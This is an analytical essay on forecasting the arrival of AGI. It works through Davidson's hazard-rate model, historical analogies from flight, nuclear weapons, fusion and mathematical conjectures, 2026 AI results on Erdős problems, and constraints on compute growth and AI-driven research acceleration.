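The average chance of AGI by 2040 is 26% with equal weights and 25% with the new weights. Among the four rises, the absence of AGI so far makes the later ones relatively more likely, because fewer years would have passed at the high rate. If the forecaster is certain that one of the four happened, updating on that absence therefore slightly raises the forecast, from 31% to 32%.

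This effect is stronger if the tenfold rise is equally likely to have come at any time since 1956. The absence of AGI so far then moves the median change date from 1991 to 2004 and raises the forecast for 2040 from 23% to 27%. The shift towards recent dates comes from that absence alone, not from advances such as AlexNet or ChatGPT, so the same calculation would give the same dates for any other technology pursued without success since 1956, even one that had made no progress.

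### Milestones as evidence

The coal data reveal a change because they contain events, so a forecaster also needs events to learn the shape of AGI's hazard. Three sources are the dates of other inventions, the growth of the inputs to AI research, and the milestones that AI systems have passed on the way to AGI.

Suppose, as an invented example, that someone in 1956 had listed the abilities a machine would need before it could be AGI, and that researchers had achieved three of them by the end of 2011 and three more since then. If the rate of reaching milestones rose k-fold in 2012, each of the six had a chance of 15k/(56 + 15k) of falling in the later period. The probability of three in each period is 9% if k is 1, 29% if k is 5, and 16% if k is 10. A forecaster who started with equal weights on these three values should now put 17% on no change, 54% on the fivefold rise and 29% on the tenfold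 one. The six milestones are stronger evidence about the multiplier than 71 years without AGI. If the same multiplier applies to AGI, combining both kinds of evidence raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 17% to 20%.

Real AI milestones are harder to use as evidence about the hazard. A list written today will overrepresent what recent systems can do, because those abilities come to mind most easily, and this makes recent progress look faster than it was. Even if milestones are being reached faster, the hazard for AGI may not be higher, since the remaining abilities may be the hard ones. Chess once seemed to require general intelligence, but the computer that beat the world champion in 1997 was good only at chess.

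Some projects have precursors that everyone would recognise. Davidson's example is a large civilisation on Mars. Obvious signs would appear long before it, so their absence rules one out for the near future. He suggests using his method to forecast when such signs will appear, instead of when the event itself will happen. For other goals, forecasters can measure progress and extrapolate it, as they have done with the number of transistors on a chip. AI has many benchmarks, but nobody knows which score on which benchmark would amount to AGI.

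Some forecasters try to supply the missing scale by estimating how much computation AGI needs and projecting when developers will have it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the link between matching the brain's computing power and having AGI is an assumption nobody has demonstrated.

Such forecasts can also change quickly. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reports that Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimate had a median of 2052 for AI with an impact comparable to the industrial revolution, and that two years later she moved it to 2040. In Davidson's model with yearly trials and a first-trial probability of 1/300, the same two years lower the yearly chance of AGI only from 1/364 to 1/366. The model updates only on years without AGI, so progress toward AGI cannot raise its estimate of the rate.

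### The evidence Davidson leaves out

Davidson's forecaster, isolated since 1956, does not know what AI systems can do, how their designs compare with the brain, what AI researchers expect, or what fraction of the work is already done. Davidson leaves this evidence out to provide a starting point that people can accept before they argue about these things, and can adjust afterward. He admits that some people consider the excluded evidence the most important. He also says his approach is not useful when better evidence is available, such as when a company has already announced the release date of its next phone.

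In 2021, Davidson lowered his model's near-term forecast because AI was not close to human performance at tasks such as being a good parent, running a company, writing a novel and conducting scientific research. That reason is less persuasive now that AI systems can solve very difficult mathematics problems and some academics argue that AGI already exists. A forecaster who starts from his model in 2026 may need to raise the forecast by a large amount.

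Bayes' rule shows how much the capabilities of today's AI systems could change the estimate. Davidson's central estimate, updated to count 2025 as a year without AGI, is a 4.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. If systems this capable are three times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by then as in one where it does not, the estimate rises to 13%. If they are ten times as likely, it rises to 33%. A sceptic might think such systems are just as likely in a world where AGI is a century away, in which case the estimate should stay at 4.6%. The choice of this ratio can therefore matter more than anything in the model, and the 71 years without AGI do not help to determine it.

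A forecaster should also count each piece of evidence only once. If someone chooses a rate multiplier of 5 because of what language models can do, then tripling the odds for the same reason counts that evidence twice and raises the chance of AGI by 2040 from 22% to 46%.

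## Whether the rate of invention jumps: flight, nuclear energy and mathematics

A forecaster who thinks the hazard of AGI jumped in the 2010s believes that a search can fail for decades and then suddenly have a good chance of success. The record of AGI cannot be used to test this belief, but for inventions that did arrive, one can compare the years before and after the advance that supposedly made each possible. Powered flight and the atomic bomb are natural cases. Controlled fusion is also a useful comparison because its researchers had such an advance and still have no power station. Mathematics offers a much larger sample, and AI systems have recently begun to change it.

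### Powered flight

In 1799 the English engineer George Cayley sketched an aircraft with fixed wings, a tail and a separate means of propulsion. Ten years later he wrote that it needed an engine that gave more power for its weight than muscles do, but the steam engines of his day were far too heavy. Gottlieb Daimler and Wilhelm Maybach built a light petrol engine in Germany in 1885. Inventors failed for the 86 years from 1800 through 1885, and the Wright brothers flew 18 years later, in December 1903.

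An observer in 1886 had some reason to expect better odds of flight, because Cayley had already identified engines' low power per kilogram as the obstacle, and anyone could measure it. Using the price of brain-scale computing to date a change in AI's hazard rate has the same advantage, but dating the change to 2012 does not.

A light engine was not enough, however. Samuel Langley's 1903 aircraft had an engine of about 52 horsepower, against about 12 for the Wrights', but it fell into the Potomac twice, the second time nine days before the Wrights succeeded. The Wrights had spent years on gliders learning how to balance and steer. Wilbur Wright later recalled telling his brother in 1901 that people would not fly for fifty years. The light engine had appeared 16 years earlier, and Wilbur was as well placed as anyone to judge, but he still thought the hazard rate was low.

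### Nuclear weapons

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933 but knew of no element that would sustain one. Five years later, in December 1938, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found that uranium bombarded with neutrons yields barium, a much lighter element. Within weeks Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch explained that the nucleus had split. The first bomb exploded in a test in July 1945, less than seven years after the discovery of fission.

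By the spring of 1939, groups in Paris and New York had shown that fission releases additional neutrons, so a chain reaction was possible in principle. Niels Bohr still said that year that nobody could make a bomb without turning the United States into one huge factory. He was roughly right about the scale of the effort. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, puts the cost of the Manhattan Project at about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. A commenter on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements* argues that people wrongly attribute the bomb's sudden appearance to physics alone, because producing enough uranium and plutonium was also part of the technical progress. The hazard rate after 1938 therefore depended on how much governments were willing to spend, which the war greatly increased.

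Grace also points out that by the time scientists understood the bomb was possible, it was already worth a huge attempt. This limits the comparison with AGI, which researchers have pursued openly since 1956. Hardly anyone had tried and failed to build an atomic bomb before 1938, so there was little record of failure for the discovery of fission to overturn.

### Controlled fusion

Fusion researchers have announced a new era several times. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, who led India's nuclear programme, predicted that researchers would find a way to control the release of fusion energy within two decades. In January 1958 British scientists said their ZETA machine had very probably achieved fusion, but they withdrew the claim a few months later.

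A more solid advance came in 1968, when Soviet physicists reported that their tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic chamber, confined hot gas much better than rival designs. A British team confirmed the temperatures in 1969 with its own instruments, and other laboratories soon copied the general method. Governments began to fund fusion research seriously in 1951, so by the end of 1968 researchers had gone 18 years without a fusion power station. They have now gone another 58 years without one.

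Fusion researchers made progress throughout. In 1997 the European tokamak JET produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating. In December 2022 an American laboratory fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a fuel pellet and got 3.15 megajoules back, although the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid. If the event is defined as getting more energy out than reached the fuel, it arrived after 54 years, by a method other than the tokamak, but no one has yet sold electricity from fusion.

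### The missing failures

The three searches can test the rate multiplier from the earlier models. Suppose a forecaster starts with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and one virtual success, and has seen n years of failure when the enabling step comes. If the step multiplies the rate by k, the chance of arrival in the next m years is km/(99 + n + km). The table compares a step that leaves the rate unchanged (k = 1) with one that raises it tenfold (k = 10).

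| Search, with the year it starts and the year of the step | Failed years before the step | Years from the step to arrival | Chance of arrival in that time, no jump | Chance, tenfold jump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Powered flight (1800, 1885) | 86 | 18 | 9% | 49% |
| Atomic bomb (1934, 1938) | 5 | 7 | 6% | 40% |
| Fusion power (1951, 1968) | 18 | None after 58 | 33% | 83% |

The date of the first flight is 3.1 times as probable under the tenfold jump as under no jump, and the date of the bomb is 4.1 times as probable. Multiplied together, these ratios favour the jump by 13 to 1. But 58 years without fusion power are only a quarter as probable under the jump, which reduces the ratio to about 3 to 1. A second case like fusion would reduce it to 0.8 to 1, slightly against the jump.

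The conclusion depends on how many failures are in the sample, and a list of celebrated inventions has none. There may be many advances that seemed to open a new era and then led nowhere, but nobody keeps a register of them. Davidson tried to correct for the missing failures in his list of 11 successful technologies.

Hindsight also affects the choice of dates. Compared with the best-fitting constant rate, the best-fitting jump from a rate of zero makes the arrival date more probable by a factor equal to the whole wait divided by the wait after the step. For flight, a step in 1885 gives a factor of 104/18, or 5.8. Choosing the glider of 1902, the first that the Wrights could fully control, gives a factor of 104. The closer the chosen step is to the arrival, the stronger the evidence for a jump appears, and historians can nearly always find a step close by. Another commenter in the discussion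 of the bomb objects to choosing the time window and the measure afterwards to fit a narrative.

### Jumps in technological trends

Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts studied a larger group of cases, 38 measures of technology such as the height of the tallest building and the speed of the fastest Atlantic crossing, and wrote down the rules they used. They extrapolated each measure from its past values and expressed any departure from the trend in years of progress. For example, a measure that had been rising by 2 units a year and then gained 200 units in five years made 100 years of progress in that time, so it was 95 years ahead of its trend.

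AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) identifies ten events that put a measure more than a century ahead of a clear trend, including the atomic bomb. Over about a thousand years, explosives had gone from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT, which the report counts as roughly 7,000 years of progress at the old rate. It found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, so whether even this most famous case counts as a jump depends on the measure.

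About a third of the trends had at least one large, clear jump, and such jumps occurred at an average rate of 0.1% a year per trend. At that rate, a given trend has a 1.3% chance of such a jump by 2040 and 7% by 2100. The researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps, so they consider their figures at best an upper limit for technology in general. Two trends concerned AI, and neither jumped. Computer chess improved smoothly, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of a very short trend in image recognition.

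Still, the hazard of a first arrival can rise steeply without any jump in the underlying technology. Aeroplanes flew a few hundred feet in 1903, and their range grew over the next 16 years, but they could not compete with ships on speed across the Atlantic until one could fly about 1,600 miles without landing. John Alcock and Arthur Brown did so in 1919, crossing about four times as fast as the best liners and putting the speed record 351 years ahead of its trend. Over those 16 years, the chance of a non-stop crossing in any one year had risen from almost nothing to very high. Grace thinks that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted the similar jump that came with the intercontinental missile in 1957. If a forecaster can see both the trend and the threshold, the date when the trend will reach the threshold is a better guide than the number of years without success.

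The study gives some support to the view that a jump starts a period of faster progress. Fifteen of the 38 trends changed speed sharply, and in 14 of those at least one change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking.

### How long conjectures stay open

Many mathematical problems have known starting dates, including those that remain unsolved. Bergal's *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* describes how AI Impacts took the conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when each was posed and resolved, and updated the list in 2020. The researchers used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical statisticians use for patients who are still alive when a study ends. At each age, it divides the number of conjectures resolved by the number still open and under observation. An unresolved conjecture therefore counts in the denominator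 for as long as it has been open.

The share of conjectures still open after t years closely follows an exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years. This implies a constant hazard of 0.59% a year, or about 1 in 170, the figure Davidson used for this reference class. On this evidence, a conjecture that has been open for a century is about as likely to be resolved next year as a new one.

Bergal cautions that people may remember an old conjecture mainly because someone proved it, and that they are more likely to remember the hard ones. Bergal also notes that the part of the curve covering the oldest conjectures is based on few cases.

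Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, studied how long conjectures take to be solved, using 144 from Wikipedia, of which 60 were solved and 84 open. They simulated lists of conjectures in which the number posed grew by 2% a year, roughly in line with world population, and looked for distributions of waiting times that reproduced the real list. A constant hazard of 1% a year fitted well, but a lognormal and two other curves fitted about as well. Hisano and Sornette concluded that they had too little data to choose between them. They also suspected that the list missed many conjectures that mathematicians had settled within a few decades.

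Their forecast shows how easily a survival calculation can go wrong by ignoring the time that has already passed. They gave a 41% chance that someone would settle the P versus NP problem, a question about the limits of computing, by 2024. The problem was posed in 1971, and 41% is the chance of settling a conjecture within 53 years at a hazard of 1% a year. But by 2012 the problem had already gone unsolved for 41 years, so the same hazard gives only about an 11% chance for the next 12 years. It was still open in 2024.

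Neither study can show whether the hazard jumped at a particular date, because both sort conjectures by age. If every open conjecture became ten times easier in the same year, the extra solutions would be spread over conjectures aged 5, 50 and 150, and the curve might still look exponential. Detecting a jump requires a fixed list of open conjectures and a count of how many are solved in each calendar year.

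### Open problems and AI in 2026

Such a list now exists, though it covers only a few months. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed more than a thousand problems, and Thomas Bloom keeps a catalogue of them. In August 2026 Bloom chose 68 still-open statements he considered especially difficult and interesting. He and Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI turned them into a test, with each written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

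Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave five AI models one attempt at each of 68 problems, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. GPT-6 Astra resolved two, and the other four models resolved none. At the old hazard of 0.59% a year, mathematicians would have needed about five years to resolve two. Further attempts with larger budgets raised Astra's total to five. One of these was a question Erdős dated to 1931, which Astra settled with a counterexample for $405.

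Repeated attempts show, as a single run could not, that the problems do not all have the same chance of being solved per attempt. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts and another in all four, but made 172 attempts on 56 others and solved none. The model could solve some of the problems but not most of them, at least with budgets of that size.

On October 6, OpenAI published far more results, in 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model and grouped into 372 families of related results. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people or AI systems had solved 17 of Bloom's 68 problems by October 29, many of them through this release. At the old hazard, the expected number of solutions over three months was about 0.1. Taken at face value, the rate rose about 170-fold, or 100-fold if the old hazard was the 1% that Hisano and Sornette estimated.

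This multiplier is certainly too high for forecasting the coming years. The new models tried a stock of old problems for the first time and solved those within reach, as Astra's repeated attempts suggest. If a quarter of the remaining problems were solved every three months, about 35 of the 51 still open would be solved within a year. Solutions seem more likely to come in bursts, when a stronger model appears or someone spends much more on each problem.

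Some of the manuscripts have also been checked more thoroughly than others. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. By late November, about 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If that share holds across the 372 families, about 156 would still be proved even if every other proof failed. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs without a Lean version will contain errors, possibly serious ones.

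Even when a result has a Lean proof, a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question and judge whether the answer matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026). According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), the number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at 30 of the manuscripts in his field and found seven relevant, and only one had a formal proof.

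The number of failures matters here as much as it does for the inventions. Adamczewski and Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that companies announce their successes but not their failures. OpenAI did say that it had posed about 4,000 problems to the model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, or about eleven for each published family. Sutherland wants the company to publish the unsolved ones too. Bloom's list avoids the difficulty because he chose it before the results came out and every unsolved problem stays on it.

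The jump in mathematics seems to date from 2026. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had found the solutions in existing papers that Bloom did not know about (The Decoder, *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*). Adamczewski and Bloom say that many of the Erdős problems AI solved were obscure and needed only small changes to familiar techniques. They except a few famous ones, including the unit distance conjecture, which an OpenAI model disproved in May 2026.

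Mathematics is the best evidence that the hazard of long-sought results can rise steeply, because its sample includes the problems that remain unsolved. It is weaker evidence about the size of any jump for AGI. A model can attack the same conjecture many times for a few hundred dollars per attempt, and a program can check each proof immediately. Nobody can attempt to build AGI that cheaply, and no program can verify that the result is AGI. Progress in AI also caused the jump in mathematics, so that jump is not independent of the other evidence about what current models can do.

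## Counting research inputs instead of years

AI models attempted thousands of mathematical problems within a few months of 2026, so the number of years a problem had been open was a poor guide to its chance of being solved that autumn. Years can be an equally poor measure of the effort to build AGI. Developers put far more computing power and people into AI in 2025 than in 1975, but a model with yearly trials gives both years the same weight. A forecaster can instead define the hazard per unit of research input, then use the expected growth of that input to calculate a hazard per year.

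### A hazard per doubling

Suppose AGI has a hazard of 2% for each doubling of the computing power that goes into training the largest AI system. The number of doublings in a year is the base-2 logarithm of the yearly growth factor, so

hazard per year = hazard per doubling × log₂(growth factor)

If computing power grows fivefold a year, it doubles 2.32 times a year, which gives an annual hazard of 4.6%. If it grows 1.4-fold a year, it doubles about once every two years, and the annual hazard is 1.0%. The table starts in 2027 and varies only the growth rate after 2030.

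| Growth in computing power | Hazard per year | AGI by 2040 | AGI by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x a year throughout | 4.6% | 45% | 97% |
| 5x to the end of 2030, then 2x | 4.6%, then 2.0% | 31% | 79% |
| 5x to the end of 2030, then 1.4x | 4.6%, then 1.0% | 24% | 57% |
| 5x to the end of 2030, then none | 4.6%, then zero | 17% | 17% |

The third row has the same shape as the falling profile, but here the drop has a cause, so evidence about chip factories and power stations can help us estimate when the drop comes and how large it is. The median date in that row is 2083, compared with 2041 if fivefold growth continued.

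Fivefold growth a year cannot continue for long, as it would multiply computing power 1.2 billion times by 2040. Even 1.4-fold growth a year from 2031 to the end of the century would multiply it 12 billion times. If that slower growth stopped at the end of 2059, the chance of AGI by 2100 would be 37% instead of 57%.

A forecaster who is unsure of the hazard per doubling also has to lower the estimate as doublings pass without AGI. With one virtual success and an average hazard of 2% per doubling at the start of 2027, the probabilities in the third row become 21% by 2040 and 46% by 2100.

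### Davidson's counts of researchers and computing power

Davidson ran his model with three kinds of trial. The table gives his 2021 estimates of the chance of AGI by the end of 2036.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with the clock starting in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| A 1% rise in total researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
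| A 1% rise in the computing power of the largest system | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

He justifies counting percentage increases with a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ

A is the level of AI technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is a constant. The exponent φ describes how past progress affects present research. When φ is positive, earlier discoveries make researchers more productive, and when it is negative, ideas get harder to find. Davidson assumes φ is less than 1, because otherwise the growing number of researchers in the twentieth century should have sped up progress, and it did not.

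Dividing both sides by A^φ and adding up over time shows that A^(1−φ) is proportional to total researcher-years, if A started from a low level. Each 1% rise in researcher-years therefore raises A by a fixed percentage, whether the field is young or old. If φ is 0.5, that percentage is 2%. Davidson assumes that each 1% improvement in the technology has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% rise in researcher-years also has a constant chance of producing it.

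That second assumption is disputable. He could have given each absolute increase in A the same chance, which would make the hazard grow along with the technology. He prefers percentages because nobody knows the required effort to within several powers of ten, and because it seems to him that each successive 1% brings a similar amount of qualitative progress.

He sets the first-trial probability by assuming that his calendar-year model is right for a field with ordinary growth, which he puts at 4.3% a year, the average for American researchers from 1930 to 2014. Peer-reviewed AI papers increased by about 11% a year over the two decades before 2019, and at that rate a year contains about 2.5 times as many trials as in an ordinary field. The forecast rises less than proportionally, from 4.2% to 7.9%, because the years since 1956 also contain 2.5 times as many failures. If ordinary growth is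 8.6% a year, at the high end for individual fields, the forecast is 5.1%.

To count computing power as a research input, he converts it into researcher-years. Over seven years, researchers cut the computation needed for a given score on ImageNet, an image-recognition test, by a factor of 44, or 5.5 doublings. The field's total researcher-years roughly doubled over a similar period, so he treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of computing power. On his assumptions about prices and spending, the largest system's computing power doubled about 59 times between 1956 and GPT-3 in 2020. He expected another 11 doublings by 2036 if the largest training run then cost $100 million, and 21 if it cost $100 billion. These give probabilities of 7% and 13%, and imply a hazard of about 0.7% per doubling in 2020.

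He also tried two estimates from biology. A human brain performs about 10^24 operations in its first 30 years, and all the nervous systems in the history of evolution performed perhaps 10^41. Each version gives a 50% chance of AGI by the time the largest training run reaches that total. The evolutionary version starts counting at 10^21 operations, his stricter hardware threshold. From there to 10^41 is 66 doublings, and GPT-3 had covered eight of them, so the hazard in 2020 was 1 in 74 per doubling, or 1.3%. The forecast for 2036 is 13% with the cheaper training run and 22% with the expensive one.

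Davidson's 15% averages these versions with another that also has a late start date. Without any late start dates, it would be about 12%. The evolutionary estimate deserves little weight by itself, since AI developers have no obvious reason to repeat evolution's work, and he does not literally believe any of the biological hypotheses.

Computing power has since grown much faster than his cheaper scenario allowed. According to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, which the careers charity 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026, developers on current trends could train a model with about 2 × 10^28 operations by around 2028. That would be 16 doublings above GPT-3, reached eight years before Davidson's deadline. Under the evolutionary version, the hazard per doubling would have dropped to 1.1% by then. The 2% in the worked example is therefore higher than either version of his model supports, so a forecaster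 who uses it must be relying on something else, probably what current AI systems can do.

### The argument that the hazard falls after 2030

In an essay for the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025), Dwarkesh Patel wrote that AGI would come "this decade or bust", or more exactly that after this decade "the yearly probability of AGI craters". The computation used to train leading systems had been more than quadrupling each year. He argued that limits on chips, electricity and the share of the economy that could be spent on training would end this growth by about 2030. Progress would then have to come mostly from better algorithms, and researchers would already have found the easiest improvements to deep learning.

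80,000 Hours reaches a similar conclusion, defining AGI as a system that does almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. It expects the yearly probability of AGI to fall substantially if AI that can contribute to AI research does not arrive by some point between 2028 and 2032. It also argues that the supply of talented researchers limits growth. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and a workforce that has to double every one to three years eventually runs out of talented recruits. If growth in both computing power and the number of researchers slows sharply, progress that used to take two years might take five to seven.

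That stretch corresponds to a hazard between two-fifths and two-sevenths of its earlier level. The worked example has a steeper drop, from 4.6% to 1.0%, because it makes the hazard depend on computing power alone. "Craters" fits the worked example but is a strong word for a fall by a factor of two or three.

The fall also depends on Davidson's choice to count percentage increases. If every operation had the same chance of producing AGI, fivefold annual growth would make the hazard 125 times as high in 2030 as in 2027, and the hazard would keep rising afterwards, only more slowly. AGI would always be likely to arrive soon in a world full of enormous computers. But almost all trials so far would have taken place in the past year or two, so seventy years of failure would be nearly irrelevant, and the forecast would rest on a guess about the chance per operation.

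Davidson would ideally have counted percentage increases in all the computing power that AI research has ever used, but he chose the largest system because it is easier to measure. If yearly use had been growing fivefold and then stayed level, the largest system would stop growing and the hazard would drop to zero at once. Total use would still rise, so at 2% per doubling the hazard would be 1.7% in the first level year and 0.3% in the tenth. This slower decline seems more realistic, because researchers with a fixed supply of computers can still try new ideas on them.

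### Chips, money and electricity

Patel's first premise, that computing power cannot keep growing fourfold or fivefold a year, has held up well. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite growth in training compute of four to five times a year since 2010, but note that data since 2024 are scarce. They estimate that the world's stock of AI chips grows about 3.3 times a year, and training runs cannot outgrow the supply of chips indefinitely.

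Companies can grow their training runs faster than their total research computing power for a while. In 2024 OpenAI used only about 10% of its research computing power on final training runs and the rest on experiments. A company that moved everything to one run could make it ten times larger, or 3.3 doublings, which adds 6.6% to the cumulative hazard in the worked example. It could do this only once, and it would give up the experiments that produce better algorithms.

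AI chips are nearing a production limit. 80,000 Hours reports that they already take up about half of the most advanced production capacity at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes nearly all of them. Once that share doubles, AI chip output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories need lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML, which even at maximum output might support only 20% annual growth in world chip production from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, available computing power would grow about 1.5-fold a year. In the worked example, that growth rate after 2030 gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2040 and 63% by 2100.

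Money is a weaker constraint so far. The same article puts the yearly revenue of the leading AI companies at about $100 billion and says it has at least tripled each year, growing 4.7 times in 2025 and 5.5 times so far in 2026. Revenue at this level could pay for training runs of $10 billion. But if it kept tripling each year, it would reach $73 trillion in six years, which is most of current world economic output, so the trend must break by the early 2030s unless AI makes the economy much larger. Developers would need trillions of dollars for the next hundredfold increase after 2028, and their ability to raise it depends on whether AI is earning trillions by then.

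Electricity lies in between. If AI chips keep selling at the current rate, they will use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would take 40%. Because power is a small part of the cost of running AI, companies could pay two or three times the usual price for new supply, but power stations take years to build, and local opposition can stop projects. Cunningham and colleagues mention that such opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

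So growth in computing power will probably slow around 2030, but how much it will slow is much less certain. In the table above, doubling every year after 2030 instead of every two years raises the chance of AGI by 2100 from 57% to 79%. Very high profits could pay for some of that extra growth. ASML and TSMC have never had customers who stood to earn trillions of dollars from more chips.

### Whether better algorithms depend on more hardware

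Researchers also learn to get more from the same hardware. 80,000 Hours estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of three each year. Combined with fourfold growth in hardware, this makes effective computing power grow twelvefold each year.

If algorithms kept improving at that speed after hardware slowed, the hazard would fall by a little less than half. A hazard of 1.2% per doubling of effective computing power still gives 4.6% a year when hardware grows fivefold and efficiency threefold. When hardware growth drops to 1.4-fold, effective computing power grows 4.2-fold and the hazard is 2.5%. The chance of AGI is then 33% by 2040 and 85% by 2100. If algorithmic progress slows in the same proportion as hardware, the figures return to 24% and 57%.

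Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, argue for the lower pair. They assume that experiments are the bottleneck in finding better algorithms and that experiments need computing power. In their version of Jones's model, algorithmic progress settles at a rate proportional to the growth rate of experimental computing power. The growth rate of an AI agent's time horizon is then proportional to that of total computing power, so halving one rate halves the other. Under OpenAI's spending plans, in which the growth of computing power slows from about 2028, the model projects that agents able to complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate will arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years.

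They tested one step of the argument on two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share a training method but differ in size. On logarithmic scales, time horizon rose with training compute along roughly the same straight line in both families, and a single slope accounted for about 91% of the variation. The trend flattened somewhat among the largest models, and most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks. The test supports a steady link between compute and ability at a fixed level of technique, but it does not show that experiments limit the discovery of new techniques, an assumption the forecast depends on.

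Other work partly supports that assumption. Cunningham and colleagues discuss research by Gundlach and others, which found that recent algorithms save much more computation at large scale than at small scale. In the extreme case, a better algorithm is useless until someone has a large enough computer to use it, so when hardware stops growing, AI ability soon stops improving too.

Progress since 2024 fits strict proportionality less well. The length of software tasks that AI agents can complete now doubles about every four months, up from every seven, although growth in pretraining, the first and traditionally largest stage of training, slowed somewhat. 80,000 Hours attributes the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct solutions. The gain was partly a one-time effect, because reinforcement learning went from a tiny fraction of training compute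 in 2024 to most of it now, and can grow only as fast as the total from here. Still, a new method sped up progress without a matching increase in hardware, and 80,000 Hours expects at least one more such method before 2030. A forecast that the hazard will stay low for decades after 2030 must assume that no comparable method appears in that time.

### AI that speeds up AI research

Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the people behind the scenario *AI 2027*, replied to Patel's essay that progress in algorithms will accelerate once AI systems can write software better than the best programmers. He argued that an advance that seems due in 2032 may then come within months. The supply of research labour would grow with the supply of chips, even if there were few humans to hire.

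The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), which Kokotajlo helped to build, simulates this process. It extrapolates the trend in time horizons, slowing it as growth in chips and staff slows and speeding it up as AI takes over research. The first milestone is a system that can replace all of a company's programmers. The second is a system with the "research taste" of the best human researcher, meaning skill in choosing and interpreting experiments. After that, progress depends on whether AI's taste improves faster than good ideas become scarce. In most runs, most of the progress towards AGI comes from software.

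Some runs of the simulation go from full automation of research to superintelligence within months, while others stall until developers get more hardware. With the parameters of one of its authors, Eli Lifland, only 43% of runs go from the first milestone to superintelligence within three years, though he puts the chance at 60% after allowing for factors the model omits. The team acknowledges that many of the parameters are guesses. A better treatment of research automation was the main reason the new model's dates for automated programming were three to five years later than those of the team's previous model.

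Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be for progress to accelerate without any growth in people or hardware. They multiply three quantities, and the product has to exceed 1:

- the percentage by which algorithms improve when research effort rises by 1%;
- the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes one point more capable;
- the number of points by which AI becomes more capable when algorithms improve by 1%.

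They assume that 1% more research effort improves algorithms by 1%, since both have been growing about threefold a year. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. A 1% improvement in algorithms adds about 0.065 points on this index. To complete the loop, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by 1%, or about 15% per point.

They estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on programmers' productivity. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Meeting the threshold over that period would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

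The comparison could be wrong in either direction. The authors think the engineers' fourfold figure is very likely too high, and programming is only part of research, so the true value may be well below 9%. But the average also hides a rise. According to 80,000 Hours, the gain that Anthropic's staff reported went from 1.25 times to four times in seven months. If the index rose about one point a month, that is 18% per point, which is above the threshold, although a staff survey is weak evidence for such a precise estimate.

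The threshold is just as uncertain. The 15% rests on an estimate that algorithms improve threefold a year. The paper also cites a 2026 estimate of tenfold for all stages of training together, which would cut the threshold to about 7%. Another estimate, of 2.5-fold for pretraining at the largest scale, would raise it to 18%. "Not yet self-sustaining" is the best reading of the present figures, but a 7% threshold would reverse it, because the paper's own 9% would already be enough. In a note for the research organisation METR (2026), two of its authors call the calibration "very loose and meant to be a first draft" and say that they cannot rule out a rapid, extended acceleration.

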